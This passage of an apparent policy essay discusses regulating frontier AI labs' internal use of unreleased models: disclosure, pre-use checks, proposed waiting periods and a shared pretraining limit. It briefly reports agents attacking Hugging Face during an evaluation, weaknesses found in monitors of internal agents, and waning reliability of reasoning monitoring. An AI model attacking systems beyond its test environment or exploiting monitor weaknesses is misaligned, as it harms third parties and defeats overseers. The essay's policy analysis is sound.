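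Charnock and colleagues also propose that labs disclose how well they have tested their safeguards. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing details of these weaknesses would help attackers, and perhaps the models too, which is a reason to give an evaluator access and everyone else only a summary.

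### Checks before internal use

Disclosure doesn't stop a lab from using an unsafe model. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommended outside evaluation or oversight bodies for internal models, as well as regular reporting. An oversight body could refuse permission to use a model, but to be useful it would need to act before staff gave the model access to the lab's code and computing clusters.

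Dario Amodei wants to write something similar into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation that would apply only to frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a lab would have to assess risks when it starts training a new frontier model and again when staff start using it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and threats to national security. Regulators could then block training or internal use as well as release.

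That would be a large change from the state laws, under which officials receive summaries. It would also go beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for government power to "block or deter the deployment" of dangerous models.

Requiring an assessment at the start of training matters because testing a model before internal use can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so requiring an evaluation before staff could use the model would not have prevented the attack. An earlier check on whether the test environment could contain the agents might have prevented it.

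These checks cause delays, which would grow as models become more capable. If testing a model that works for days at a time takes weeks, and the lab finishes a new model every month or two, testing becomes the bottleneck. That would slow the lab's research, which is partly the aim, but it would also create pressure to approve models quickly or to define "new frontier model" narrowly.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the checks would have enough force. He expects that companies such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the letter of a reporting rule while revealing little, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Mandatory tests would also lack force unless failing one had consequences. Kwon and Casper suggest fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing other models until the company complies, and personal liability for executives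 who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. The ban would be a strong threat to a lab that relies on sales to pay for its chips.

### Limits on secret use

A more modest rule would let a lab use a new model immediately but limit how long it could do so without telling anyone outside. This would cap the lead a lab could build in secret. At 30 ECI points a year, a lab gains about 2.5 points in 30 days and 7.4 points in 90. Under its current reporting schedule, Anthropic could go seven months without mentioning a model, enough time to gain 17.5 points at that rate.

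Such a rule would place little burden on the lab, which wouldn't have to wait for approval or reveal how it made the model. Notifying a regulator would close much of the knowledge gap for governments, but it wouldn't narrow the capability gap. The public would still depend on governments to pass on what mattered.

A time limit treats ten engineers trying out a model the same as a million copies doing research. Kwon and Casper mention the alternative of capping the total computing power a lab can use to run a model before it has to comply with the rules. A lab that ran a million copies would reach the cap almost at once. The cap would be easier for officials to check than a claim about how important the work was, but it would also cover harmless uses that need a lot of computing power and miss dangerous ones that need little.

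### Amodei's speed limit

Besides proposing embedded evaluators, Amodei's September essay asked democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together. It also asked the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The November essay adds a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A lab that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that human researchers would use the time to study the new model. They could still use the model for safety and security research.

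The wait would weaken the lab's advantage from having a better research tool. In the earlier example, researchers with an unreleased model gained 12 ECI points a year on those with the released one. If the lab's capability researchers had to use the released model during the wait, they would lose about 2 points of that lead in 60 days and 3 in 90. If regulators allowed it, the lab could also sell the new model during the wait, and its customers would then have it before its own capability researchers did.

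Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October 2026. Under a 90-day wait, its capability researchers could have used Model 2 in early November, but not Model 3 or 4. The rule might not have covered these models, though, because it is meant for large jumps in capability and Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. A lab that improved its models in small steps might never trigger the wait, even if the steps added up to a large jump.

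Anthropic has started a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait. In the same example, it would lose about half a point per model. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. If all progress stopped for those six weeks, it would lose about 3.5 points at the current pace, but small-scale research has continued and staff still have Model 4. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and plans to move more than 100 others, which may slow capability research for longer than the postponement does.

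Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company decides when its security is good enough and which work counts as safety research. Deciding what counts as safety research would also be a problem under a legal waiting period, because a better way to supervise agents could both make them safer and let the lab run more of them. Embedded evaluators could check how staff use a model during the wait, but they would still have to make that judgement.

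Amodei's remaining proposal would let an agency such as CAISI stop labs from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but Diario TI notes that he doesn't propose specific levels. Without them, no one can tell whether the rule would affect the models labs have now.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. But according to thezvi, Calvin accused Anthropic of circulating a draft bill in Congress that would override significant parts of state law. State laws are the clearest US rules on internal use, so a federal law that replaced them and applied only at release would leave unreleased models with less oversight than they have now.

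### A shared limit on pretraining

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a capability limit, measured by log-perplexity and other indicators, that none of them will pass until they have reached a stated safety goal. OpenAI published his proposal along with its own scores. One possible goal is a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning, since he expects such monitoring to become less reliable. Once developers reached the goal, they would set another limit.

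The main advantage is that a lab can measure log-perplexity straight after pretraining. The limit would therefore apply before staff began using the model, whether or not the lab planned to release it and regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

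He hasn't proposed a value for the first limit. If the developers set it at 0.70, just before the range where he expects further transformative abilities, OpenAI's mathematics model would score about as far above the limit as it scores below GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI's scores fell by more than that in 2026 alone, so the labs would probably have to agree soon for the limit to matter.

A limit on pretraining could also push labs towards post-training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A lab that reached the limit could use all its chips for reinforcement learning and keep widening the gap. That is presumably why Pachocki wants other indicators alongside log-perplexity.

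The developers would also need a common test. A lab would get a lower score if it had trained on text resembling the test set, and it could stay under the limit by choosing test text that its model predicted badly. An outside body could hold a secret test set and run it on every lab's models, but it would need access to those models straight after pretraining, earlier than most evaluators get it now.

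### Rivals and the cost of acting alone

Disclosure and slowing down are both riskier for a lab if its rivals do neither. Publishing results lets outsiders check a lab's claims, but competitors can use the same information to decide where to invest. Anthropic gave this reason for cutting METR's report, while Pachocki decided that publishing OpenAI's scores was worthwhile even though it would help competitors.

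The risk of disclosure depends on the kind of information. A description of a new training method could save a rival months. A rival that learned a score, a training date or the number of agents at work might hurry, but wouldn't learn what to do. Labs could therefore disclose a good deal about the size of the gap without giving away how to close it. Explaining why progress has sped up is harder, because a convincing explanation may have to name the method. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear power and medicine have ways for officials to inspect secrets without publishing them. To do this for AI, governments would need secure facilities and enough experts to understand what they were shown.

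Slowing down may not narrow the gap if only one lab does it. Suppose one lab leads another by 5 ECI points and both progress at 30 points a year. Each releases its models after three months, so its best internal model is 7.5 points ahead of its best public one. If the leader alone slows to 15 points a year, its own gap eventually shrinks to 3.75 points, but its rival overtakes it after four months. The best internal model overall is then 7.5 points ahead of the best public one, as before, and belongs to the less cautious lab. If both labs slow to 15 points a year, the gap halves and the leader stays ahead.

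The same applies between countries. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, about 8 points behind the best closed ones. If open-weight developers gained 14 points a year more than labs that had slowed down, they would catch up in about seven months. They might not, because some of them train on the closed models' outputs. Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with controls on exporting chips to China and limits on its remote use of foreign data centres.

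Slowing down has broad support among the labs, but some people who could block it are opposed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's September call, according to The Indian Express, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a lab will sometimes slow down a little on its own. A longer slowdown would require each company to trust the others to comply, so the labs would have to disclose at least when they start training runs, how much computing power they use and how capable the resulting models are.
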